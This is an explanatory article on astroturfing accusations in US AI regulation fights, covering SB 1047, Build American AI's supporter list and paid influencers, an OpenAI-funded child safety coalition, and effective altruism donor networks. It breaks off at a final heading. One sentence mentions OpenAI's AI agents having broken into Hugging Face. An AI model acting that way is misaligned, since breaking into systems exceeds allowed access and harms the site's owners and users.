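# Astroturfing allegations in AI policy fights

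## What astroturfing means and what US law makes public

In the summer of 1985, the US insurance industry was fighting proposals in Congress to tax employee fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. Its campaign cost more than $5 million and sent lawmakers 1.6 million pieces of mail. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," said Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who had received a large amount of it, in a Washington Post report that Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reproduces. "This is generated mail." AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass. Word Histories traces the joke to 1972, when the writer Sam Smith compared that year's newly populist politicians to salesmen "hawking Astroturf".

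Astroturfing is organised political activity that hides its sponsor and is made to look like spontaneous public support. Sponsors usually work through a front group, an organisation that appears independent but that they secretly created or control. Grassroots lobbying, or urging the public to contact their lawmakers, is legal, and many organisations do it openly.

Since 2023, the two sides of the US fight over AI regulation have accused each other of astroturfing. Critics of the industry point to front groups, paid influencers and big-spending election committees. Critics of AI safety advocacy point to a network of groups funded by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Judging these accusations requires a definition of astroturfing narrow enough to exclude some groups, and scholars have not agreed on one.

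The sociologist Edward Walker, who studied the consultants companies hire to mobilise citizens, separates three meanings of "astroturfing" in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014): heavily incentivised participation, fraudulent participation (letters in the names of people who never agreed to them), and an elite campaign posing as a mass one. His later definition, in UCLA's *Dr. Edward Walker Talks “Astroturfing” and the Rise of Misinformation Campaigns* (2021), focuses entirely on the third. He defines astroturfing there as any effort to mobilise the public that keeps the mobilisation at a distance from its sponsor.

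Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues (2018), in *Digital astroturfing in politics*, define digital astroturfing as online activity that is initiated by political actors and is manufactured, deceptive and strategic. "Political actors" includes companies with a political goal, but a firm that fakes reviews of its own product does not count. Responsibility lies with whoever started the effort, even if someone else writes the posts. Kovic and colleagues think astroturfing is harder to distinguish from genuine grassroots activism offline, because sponsors do not always start a campaign or hide their part in it. They cite the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, which seems to have mixed genuine local activism with coordination by political organisations.

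Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, handle unclear cases by scoring the public and the sponsor separately. A public is authentic if its members are who they appear to be. A sponsor is sincere if it is open about being behind the campaign. Friends of Glass has real supporters but a hidden sponsor. It calls itself a movement of European citizens who favour glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. With a set of tweets against unionisation, supposedly from Amazon employees, anyone could see that Amazon was behind them, but it was doubtful that the people posting were who they claimed to be. Bell Canada did badly on both counts in 2014, when it encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps and tried to hide its role.

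### Two questions to ask of any campaign

Applying this model to the AI disputes means checking whether the supporters are real people who hold the view and whether the audience can see who is paying.

Suppose a chip company wants to kill a state bill, and a committee chair receives 10,000 letters opposing it. If the company emailed its customers under its own name, explained its objection and supplied a draft for those who agreed to sign, this is grassroots lobbying, however much it cost, because the supporters are real and the sponsor is visible. Now suppose the company instead hired a consultant to set up "Neighbors for Open Computing", with a website that doesn't mention the company. Even if the same customers sign and mean what the letters say, this is astroturfing through a front group, because the chair mistakes an industry campaign for a neighbourhood one.

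The company might instead openly pay strangers $20 a letter, whatever they think of the bill. The letters don't show real support, but the chair knows where they came from and can discount them. This is astroturfing in Walker's "heavily incentivised" sense, but not under a definition that requires a hidden sponsor. In the worst case, the consultant takes names from a marketing list and signs letters in those names on behalf of the Neighbors. The people named didn't write the letters, and outsiders can't see who paid for them.

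Alloing and colleagues count all paid participants as inauthentic, which seems hasty because a paid spokesman may believe what he says. Payment is a good reason to ask whether he is sincere, but an even better reason to ask whether the audience knew he was paid.

Funding alone doesn't make a group astroturf, or nearly every advocacy organisation would qualify. Some definitions are nearly that broad. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) borrows one from the website SourceWatch that covers seemingly grassroots groups which corporations or political interests "conceived, created and/or funded". The paper also quotes a more useful distinction from the public relations scholars Kathy Fitzpatrick and Michael Palenchar. Open coalitions and front groups both spend money, mobilise people and work behind the scenes, but coalitions do so "in the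 light of day, exposing financial backers and causes". A group with one large donor may well be unrepresentative, and critics can fairly say so, but it isn't fake if the grant is on public record and its staff believe in the cause.

### Effects on belief and trust

There is little evidence that hiding a sponsor changes minds by itself. In a 2011 study described in DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*, Charles Cho and colleagues built websites for an invented organisation called Climate Clarity and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Some saw a grassroots version urging action on global warming, while others saw an astroturf version with pages on "myths" and on the science. The researchers also varied the stated funder, using donations, ExxonMobil, a "Conservation Heritage Fund" or none. Readers of the astroturf version trusted the site less, but they still came away less certain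 about the science and more inclined to question whether humans cause warming. The effect was strongest among the least engaged. Naming the funder made no significant difference.

That last result weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy, though DeSmog suspects that a company name alone tells students much less than a press exposé would. A bigger limitation is that the two versions of the site made opposite arguments. The experiment therefore shows that doubt-raising material raises doubt, but it cannot show that presenting the material as grassroots contributed to the effect. The subtitle of *How interest groups influence public opinion*, a survey experiment in three countries on a proposed EU–US trade deal, points the same way: "Arguments matter more than the sources". Participants did notice the source, however. After seeing a named business association make a weak argument for the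 deal, 45% said that the association strongly supported it, compared with 31% in the control group.

In an experiment by Lock and Seele, people trusted an organisation exposed for astroturfing less than one running a grassroots campaign. The experiment drew on a Swiss referendum on executive pay, during which a student job agency looked for students to open fake email accounts, pose as "critical citizens" and comment online against the measure. In December 2014, business undergraduates at a German university read either a disguised account of that episode or a story in which a pro-business student association joined forces with the industry's interest group. Across 82 usable answers, trust averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale for the astroturfing organisation and 3.58 for the grassroots one. Perceived authenticity was 3.30 against 3.74, a gap that just missed statistical significance (p =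 .052). The grassroots campaign also scored below the middle of the scale on both measures. The sample was small and consisted only of students, and everyone who read the astroturfing story knew about the fake accounts, so the results show only the effect of exposed astroturfing.

Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, extend the worry to advocacy organisations in general. Sociologists usually hold that people trust such groups to genuinely represent their constituents, and Walker and Le argue that astroturfing damages that trust. Walker had earlier found that astroturf strategies often fail to achieve their aims. One example is Working Families for Wal-Mart, a campaign that collapsed because it wasn't open about its sponsor. If exposure damages a group this much, its opponents have a reason to accuse it of astroturfing whether or not the accusation is true.

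### What proof looks like

One of the few astroturfing cases that investigators have established in detail involved fake comments from both sides of a dispute over internet regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. In May 2021 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

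Broadband for America, a group funded by the largest broadband companies, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the comments. It recruited unrelated anti-regulation groups to serve as the campaign's public faces. It also relied on marketing firms to sign up real people, often in exchange for gift cards or prize entries, but the firms fabricated responses on a huge scale. Three marketing firms paid over $4.4 million to settle. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student in California used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

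The investigators used their subpoena power to obtain internal emails, planning documents, invoices and bank records, so they could show who paid, who forged and how many comments resulted. Few accusations in the AI fight rest on comparable evidence. The case also shows why the two questions need separate answers. The student had no hidden funder, and the broadband group's concealment would have been astroturfing even if every commenter had been genuine.

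### What the filings reveal

Reporters and rival campaigners have no subpoena power and work largely from public filings. These filings help identify who is paying, but they are almost useless for judging whether the supporters mean what they say.

Super PACs make the fullest disclosures. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A super PAC must itemise its spending and report to the Federal Election Commission every donor who gives more than $200 in a year. It must report large outlays for or against a candidate within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to the vote. It reports donors' names on a slower schedule, and if a donor is a nonprofit or a shell company, the filing doesn't show who funded that donor.

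A 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, may lobby freely and may do election work as long as that is not its primary activity. Its annual tax return is public and shows revenue, senior staff pay and grants to other organisations, but generally not who gave the money. The return can appear many months after the year it covers. A 501(c)(4) that buys election advertising must report the spending and name donors who gave for that sort of purpose, but donors who give for general support usually stay anonymous. These nonprofits are therefore a main channel for dark money, which is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. Sometimes a donor can be identified from another source, because private foundations must list the grants they make.

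Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The reports name the client, the bills and issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, and an approximate sum. Grassroots lobbying still falls outside the act because its requirements depend on contact with officials, and an advertisement urging viewers to call their senator doesn't count as contact. In January 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to strike a provision that would have required paid grassroots firms to register. As a partial exception, some organisations may report their spending under the tax code's broader definition of lobbying, which includes appeals to the public, but the form doesn't show how much of the total went to those appeals.

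California requires more disclosure than federal law does. Organisations that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports of their payments and the bills they worked on. An organisation without a lobbyist must also file if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter urging other people to contact officials, because state law counts that spending as a payment to influence legislation. A letter-writing campaign can therefore appear in California's public filings but not in federal ones. Committees for or against a ballot measure must name donors of $100 or more, and their advertisements must show their three largest contributors of $50,000 or more.

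### SB 1047 and preemption

Much of the quarrel began with SB 1047, a bill that California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to get yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general sue. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, after a summer in which each camp accused the other of manufacturing support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a test based on size and cost could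 miss dangerous smaller models and did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

The fight then moved to preemption, meaning federal action to override or block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a draft federal statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes Congress or a court. As of early December 2026 no act of Congress had overridden the main state laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that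 Wiener also wrote, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

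## Campaigns accused of faking public support for industry positions

### The campaign against SB 1047

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the technology industry's public campaign against the bill grew quickly the following month. Y Combinator, a San Francisco startup incubator, released a letter from founders who opposed it. Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, called the letter "grassroots" in a statement that Politico's California newsletter printed in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). He said it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours".

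More than 130 founders signed a letter opposing the bill, as did Y Combinator, which had circulated it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The bill's opponents were open about Y Combinator's role, and one of their newsletters, From the New World, described the signers as startups "led by Y Combinator". The letter was hardly grassroots, since an incubator with its own policy chief passed it around companies that rely on its support. But it doesn't look like astroturfing, because the founders were real people with an obvious interest in the bill and anyone reading the letter could see Y Combinator's name on it.

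The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) went further. It set up a website opposing the bill and published an open letter in late June, which Senator Wiener answered a week later (Fortune, 2024). It also urged voters to lobby against the bill, hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill, according to *Lies and deception*, an attack on the firm that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote before the veto. The campaign was expensive and aggressive, but the firm ran it under its own name, so its appeal to voters was ordinary grassroots lobbying.

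Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he objected to what they had told founders and the public in "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website". He also called them respected organisations and thanked them for engaging. He accused them of misdescribing the bill rather than inventing support, and there is better evidence of misdescription.

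The founders had warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right. The Markup explained that the claim came from a provision that made it perjury for developers of the largest models to lie to the state about their testing. A developer who reported honestly but failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime.

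In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz objected to his calling the firm a fearmonger and defended a narrower claim, that the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability". That claim was accurate, because developers would have had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. The firm accepted that perjury requires wilfulness but argued that executives could not safely swear to something as uncertain as the size of a future risk.

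The firm's argument about startups was less convincing. It answered the point that the bill's $100 million threshold would spare them by saying that many had raised more than that from investors, but raising that much isn't the same as spending it on training one model. Its argument was stronger for startups that modify other companies' large models, since it read the draft as setting no cost threshold for them.

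*Lies and deception* disputes two more of the firm's claims. Andreessen Horowitz said that developers would need to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes, but the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. The firm also said that the bill's emergency shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener said the rule had never applied to copies outside the developer's control, and he amended the bill to make this clear. The firm did not respond to the article's authors.

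The closest this campaign came to having a hidden sponsor was an undisclosed investment. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate the open-source community. She didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, cited Li when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Readers should have known about the investment. But a conflict of interest doesn't make Li a front group, and *Lies and deception* does not allege that the firm asked her to write the article.

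Opponents also released a poll, and supporters accused them of rigging its wording. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account used anonymous sources on the supporters' side, parodied the question as asking whether people favoured a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. The two sides then agreed on fairer wording for another poll, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. A loaded poll uses real respondents, so it isn't fake participation in the usual sense, but its wording can still create a majority. Few people have a settled view of a technical bill, so both results probably depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

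That August, Pirate Wires (2024), an outlet friendly to the industry, presented opposition from leaders in Silicon Valley, academia and Washington as a "groundswell". These were influential people who opposed it openly, and "groundswell" makes their opposition sound more popular than the evidence shows.

### Preemption and Build American AI's first advertisements

There are few documented accusations of astroturfing from the 2025 fight over preemption. Opponents complained mainly about money. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that led a coalition against the effort, objected that people behind companies like Palantir, OpenAI and Meta were "spending millions to eliminate safeguards on AI". The group was accusing them of buying influence, which could be true even if every supporter of preemption were sincere.

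Build American AI, which later attracted most of the astroturfing accusations, started out as an advertiser. It is the 501(c)(4) arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at its launch that it would spend eight figures, or at least $10 million, by the following spring on ads promoting federal AI rules over state ones. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, promised to highlight what AI offers workers and communities and to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

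Viewers of these ads could not trace the money to its original donors, which is a fair complaint about dark money. But a policy group can advertise without claiming popular support, and Axios reported no allegation that this campaign had faked it.

### Half a million "grassroots" supporters

By the spring of 2026, Build American AI was promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders put the number close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* investigated where the names came from. Data from Google and Meta showed that by the beginning of March, ads collecting sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and been viewed 10 to 12 million times. The ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the US industry "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer concluded that ads were probably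 the main source of the list, which would mean each name cost a little over a dollar. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered its questions.

Many advocacy groups find supporters through advertising, which is different from paying people for their support. Transformer thought that many of the people on the list were real, but it is much less clear what they believed they were signing. One ad said "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted much stricter regulation of AI could have agreed with either. Other ads were clearer about the group's aim and opposed "state-by-state AI rules". The group had never set out what its national standard should contain. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer found on the group's website was in a template letter to legislators,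 which included the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

Brad Carson called the list "vaporware", but he has an incentive to belittle it because he co-leads Public First Action, a rival nonprofit that favours AI regulation. Transformer also noted that his group claims to be fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, an AI company then worth $380 billion. A count of how many of the 500,000 later wrote to or called a lawmaker would be more informative than either side's label.

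The crypto industry has already used such a list as a political asset. Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates on crypto policy, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's judgment, few of its "advocates" became effective organisers, but they still helped the industry. Politicians found it harder to dismiss crypto policy as the concern of a few rich executives, and reporters who doubted that a "crypto vote" existed had to mention Stand With Crypto's numbers. Transformer expects Build American AI to follow the same model.

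The list is therefore a mild case of what Walker calls an elite campaign posing as a mass one. The people seem to be real, and the ads promoted Build American AI by name. But the word "grassroots" is misleading, because a lawmaker who hears it will assume that these people organised themselves, or at least care enough about the issue to act.

### Influencers, an AI-written news site and two X accounts

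In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The campaign had offered her money to take part, according to Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group critical of large technology companies, said that the campaign's vendors courted left-of-centre influencers with audiences interested in family and lifestyle. According to Tech Oversight, the ads did not disclose who funded them, and a Republican operative answered the request for comment.

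If Tech Oversight's description is right, the influencer campaign is a better example of astroturfing than the supporter list, because the influencers' followers could not have known that an industry group was paying for the message. The influencers were real people, though, and some may have believed what they said.

The week before Lorenz's article, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, exposed a news site called Acutus that used AI "journalists". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* summarises the findings, which appeared in the publication Model Republic. One Acutus reporter, "Michael Chen", did not exist. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy for interests including drug companies, the cryptocurrency and natural-gas lobbies and several Republican Senate campaigns. Acutus also criticised states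 that regulate AI and targeted PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the site accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism".

A made-up reporter on a site that hides its clients fails both tests, whoever the clients were. Identifying those clients is harder. PauseAI read the investigation as pointing to OpenAI, which says it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Tech Oversight blamed Leading the Future outright. Obsolete claimed only that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used the AI journalists.

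Leading the Future's statement comes close to confirming that narrower claim. "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," it wrote, adding that a vendor had apparently used the platform and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The denial may be true. The net neutrality investigation also did not show that the broadband companies knew of their vendors' fraud. But nobody with subpoena power has published this vendor's contract or emails. The public evidence connects the network to the site through a vendor, but it doesn't show that anyone at Leading the Future asked for the articles.

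Johnston and Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked "doomers", slang for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The other, "John Doomer", posed as a doomer and used violent language. Two weeks before the attack on Altman, it posted a picture of an assault rifle.

If Build American AI was behind "John Doomer", this was worse than inventing supporters, because the account made real people on the other side look dangerous. However, Obsolete repeats the finding without explaining how Lorenz and Johnston made the connection or including a response from the group. Johnston also found that sexualised bot accounts were boosting posts connected to groups that Leading the Future backs, but anyone can buy bots, so their activity alone doesn't identify the buyer.

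### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored it and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. The two organisations then pursued rival ballot measures, which they combined on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The combined measure would have required AI companies to distinguish children from adults, limited minors' use of companion chatbots and banned advertising aimed at children.

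OpenAI's support was public at this stage, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced it in a press release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, openly described the partnership's appeal in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. He said Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was important for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate".

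State filings also disclosed OpenAI's backing. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which Ann O'Leary of OpenAI signed on 22 January, the campaign committee's name begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, from California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, lists a $10 million contribution from OpenAI, and no other large donor, for a companion chatbot measure. OpenAI had reportedly pledged the same amount to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure never qualified for the ballot.

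Many other child safety advocates disliked the proposal. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two California groups wrote to lawmakers that it would shield AI companies from liability for harm to children's mental health. Common Sense Media did not answer the criticisms directly but said the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined others in urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules. Organisations the coalition approached therefore had good reason to care whether OpenAI was behind the request.

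The San Francisco Standard reported in April that several groups in a child safety coalition had not known about OpenAI's role in it. The fullest summary of its findings is Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, published on the blog of a VPN company that may have its own commercial interest in age checks. In February, outreach emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. In March, new emails asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" without mentioning OpenAI at all. The coalition's homepage and membership page also left OpenAI out. The emails named some state assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill.

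The coalition launched on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two members, unnamed in the published accounts, resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and another first heard about it when the Standard called. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join. "I don't want OpenAI to write their own rules," he told the Standard, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. An anonymous nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies.

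OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment for its article *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. OpenAI later wrote to Governor Newsom in its own name about a state bill, SB 1119. Common Sense Media's published statements discuss the merits of the measure but not the recruiting emails.

The coalition chose to tell recipients about Common Sense Media rather than OpenAI. Its best defence is that OpenAI's involvement had been on the public record since January and a suspicious recipient could have found it in a few minutes, but the recipients had no reason to be suspicious. Even some press coverage got the relationship backwards. In the words of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a local television report had OpenAI "joining forces with" the coalition,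 as if the group had existed independently.

The member organisations were real and presumably believed in the principles they endorsed, which the Standard considered vague but mostly uncontroversial. Some of them had not knowingly agreed to lend their names to an OpenAI campaign, and a parent or legislator visiting the website could not tell that it was one. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the site for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". On this evidence he was right, and this accusation has the strongest support of any made against the industry.

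## Claims that donors manufactured the demand for AI regulation

The industry's allies say that advocates of AI regulation have hidden sponsors of their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argues that organisations tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

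The strongest version of the accusation doesn't depend on anyone lying. A few wealthy donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund researchers who study AI risk, fellows who advise Congress about it, groups that lobby for bills and reporters who cover the policy fight. A senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, an aide, a campaigner and a newspaper may think these are four independent opinions when one foundation helped fund all four sources.

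Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Jacob Davis calculates in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) that nearly $490 million of that went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis, who writes from the left and has no sympathy for the AI industry, thinks the money mainly sustains "a self-selecting community of EA researchers and activists". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more than AI. Both may be right, because Robinson was describing the whole movement, which has many donors besides Coefficient.

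Davis could calculate this total because the grants are public, so the network is a poor fit for the usual meaning of astroturfing. His word "self-selecting" points to a better criticism. A foundation that looks for people who worry about AI will fund grantees who agree with one another. Their agreement is sincere and public, so it isn't astroturfing by either test, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the funder chose them partly for their views.

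### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

In 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows working on AI in Senate Democratic offices, and that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had "effectively created" Horizon (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). That December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank with a long history of advising the US government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped the Biden White House draft its executive order on AI.

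Open Philanthropy had listed its grants to both organisations on its website. Senate offices also knew that an outside body was paying their fellows, a common arrangement in Congress that scientific societies have used for decades. But a member of the public who met one of these aides would not have known who paid their salary. RAND's part in the order became public only because Politico obtained a recording of an internal meeting.

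Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the complaint about selection, since a funder can shape a debate by deciding which experts are available to take part. Still, the fellows and researchers were real people doing real jobs, and anyone who looked could find the funder.

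The reporting bothered Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Tani that the group's concern about unprecedented risks from AI was "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

Coefficient's reach has grown since. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, raises a different concern from Sacks's: if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on how highly investors value those companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40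 billion a year to American philanthropy if the listings go ahead. Donors whose fortunes come from AI have a reason to go easy on the industry as well as a reason to want it regulated.

### Who wanted SB 1047

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, and SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had received Open Philanthropy grants. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth group founded by teenagers. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit from outside the AI safety world. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, joked that this one "isn't part of our conspiracy". It wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics, and its proposal went into the same bill. Combining proposals this way is ordinary coalition bargaining, and lawmakers could see the names of all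 three sponsors.

The idea for the bill did come from a small circle. Senator Wiener got it at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The blogger also recalls that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office. This was elite persuasion, though rather haphazard. Nobody has shown that Wiener was responding to a public outcry, though he didn't need one to introduce a bill.

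The most personal accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety. Pirate Wires reported in July 2024 that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, while his nonprofit was backing a bill that required safety audits. Hendrycks then gave up his stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million. Astral Codex Ten calls the people who raised the issue trolls, which is too dismissive. If readers should have known that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Fei-Fei Li's company, they should also have known that a sponsor of the bill might profit from it. But giving up that much money is strong evidence that Hendrycks wanted the bill for its own sake.

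Supporters also pointed to allies with no obvious ties to effective altruism. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, and Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to support it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, objected that these actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI". Some of the actors dismissed the possibility of catastrophe but supported the bill anyway. In its letter to the governor, the union focused on AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs.

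Ball was right about what the endorsements showed. The actors' support was genuine: they signed under their own names and had good reasons to distrust AI companies. But it was much stronger evidence of a general wish to restrain AI than of people sharing the sponsors' fear of catastrophe. Build American AI's supporter list has a similar weakness.

AI companies were divided over the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic became more favorable after lawmakers adopted some of its suggestions. That division makes it hard to argue, as many opponents did, that the bill was a plot by the biggest developers to shut out competitors.

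The best evidence of wider support is the poll that both camps worded together, in which Californians favoured the bill by more than two to one. Astral Codex Ten reports strong support among Democrats, Republicans and tech workers. The poll refutes the claim that the bill had no popular support, but approving of a bill that a pollster has just described isn't the same as demanding one. Donor-funded organisers clearly did much of the work of putting the bill on the agenda.

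### Reporters on a donor-funded fellowship

In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms and covers their pay. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks and appeared in the story. Tani found that NBC quietly added a disclosure.

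Coefficient Giving also funds Tarbell, which has placed four fellows at Time and others at Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information and the Los Angeles Times. Semafor, which published Tani's report, also took on a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without running any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

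The reporting held up, since the subpoenas existed and several recipients described them in public. But OpenAI had a fair complaint about disclosure, because NBC hadn't told readers of the original article that an organisation in the story helped to fund its writer. A line at the foot of the page would have fixed this, and NBC should have printed it without being asked.

Much of the evidence against the industry comes from outlets whose own funding also warrants scrutiny. Tarbell, which runs the fellowship, also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that investigated Build American AI's supporter list, and the fellowship and newsletter depend on some of the same donors. The Midas Project, which exposed the AI-written news site Acutus, is much smaller. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, says it took in less than $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas. That makes a large donor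 unlikely, but it doesn't show who the donors were. Johnston also writes for Model Republic, so findings from Model Republic and the Midas Project should not count as two independent sources.

None of this makes their findings wrong. Transformer worked from Google's and Meta's published advertising data, which anyone can check. Readers have more reason to be cautious when these outlets infer a motive or a hidden connection from evidence they don't show.

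### OpenAI's search for hidden backers

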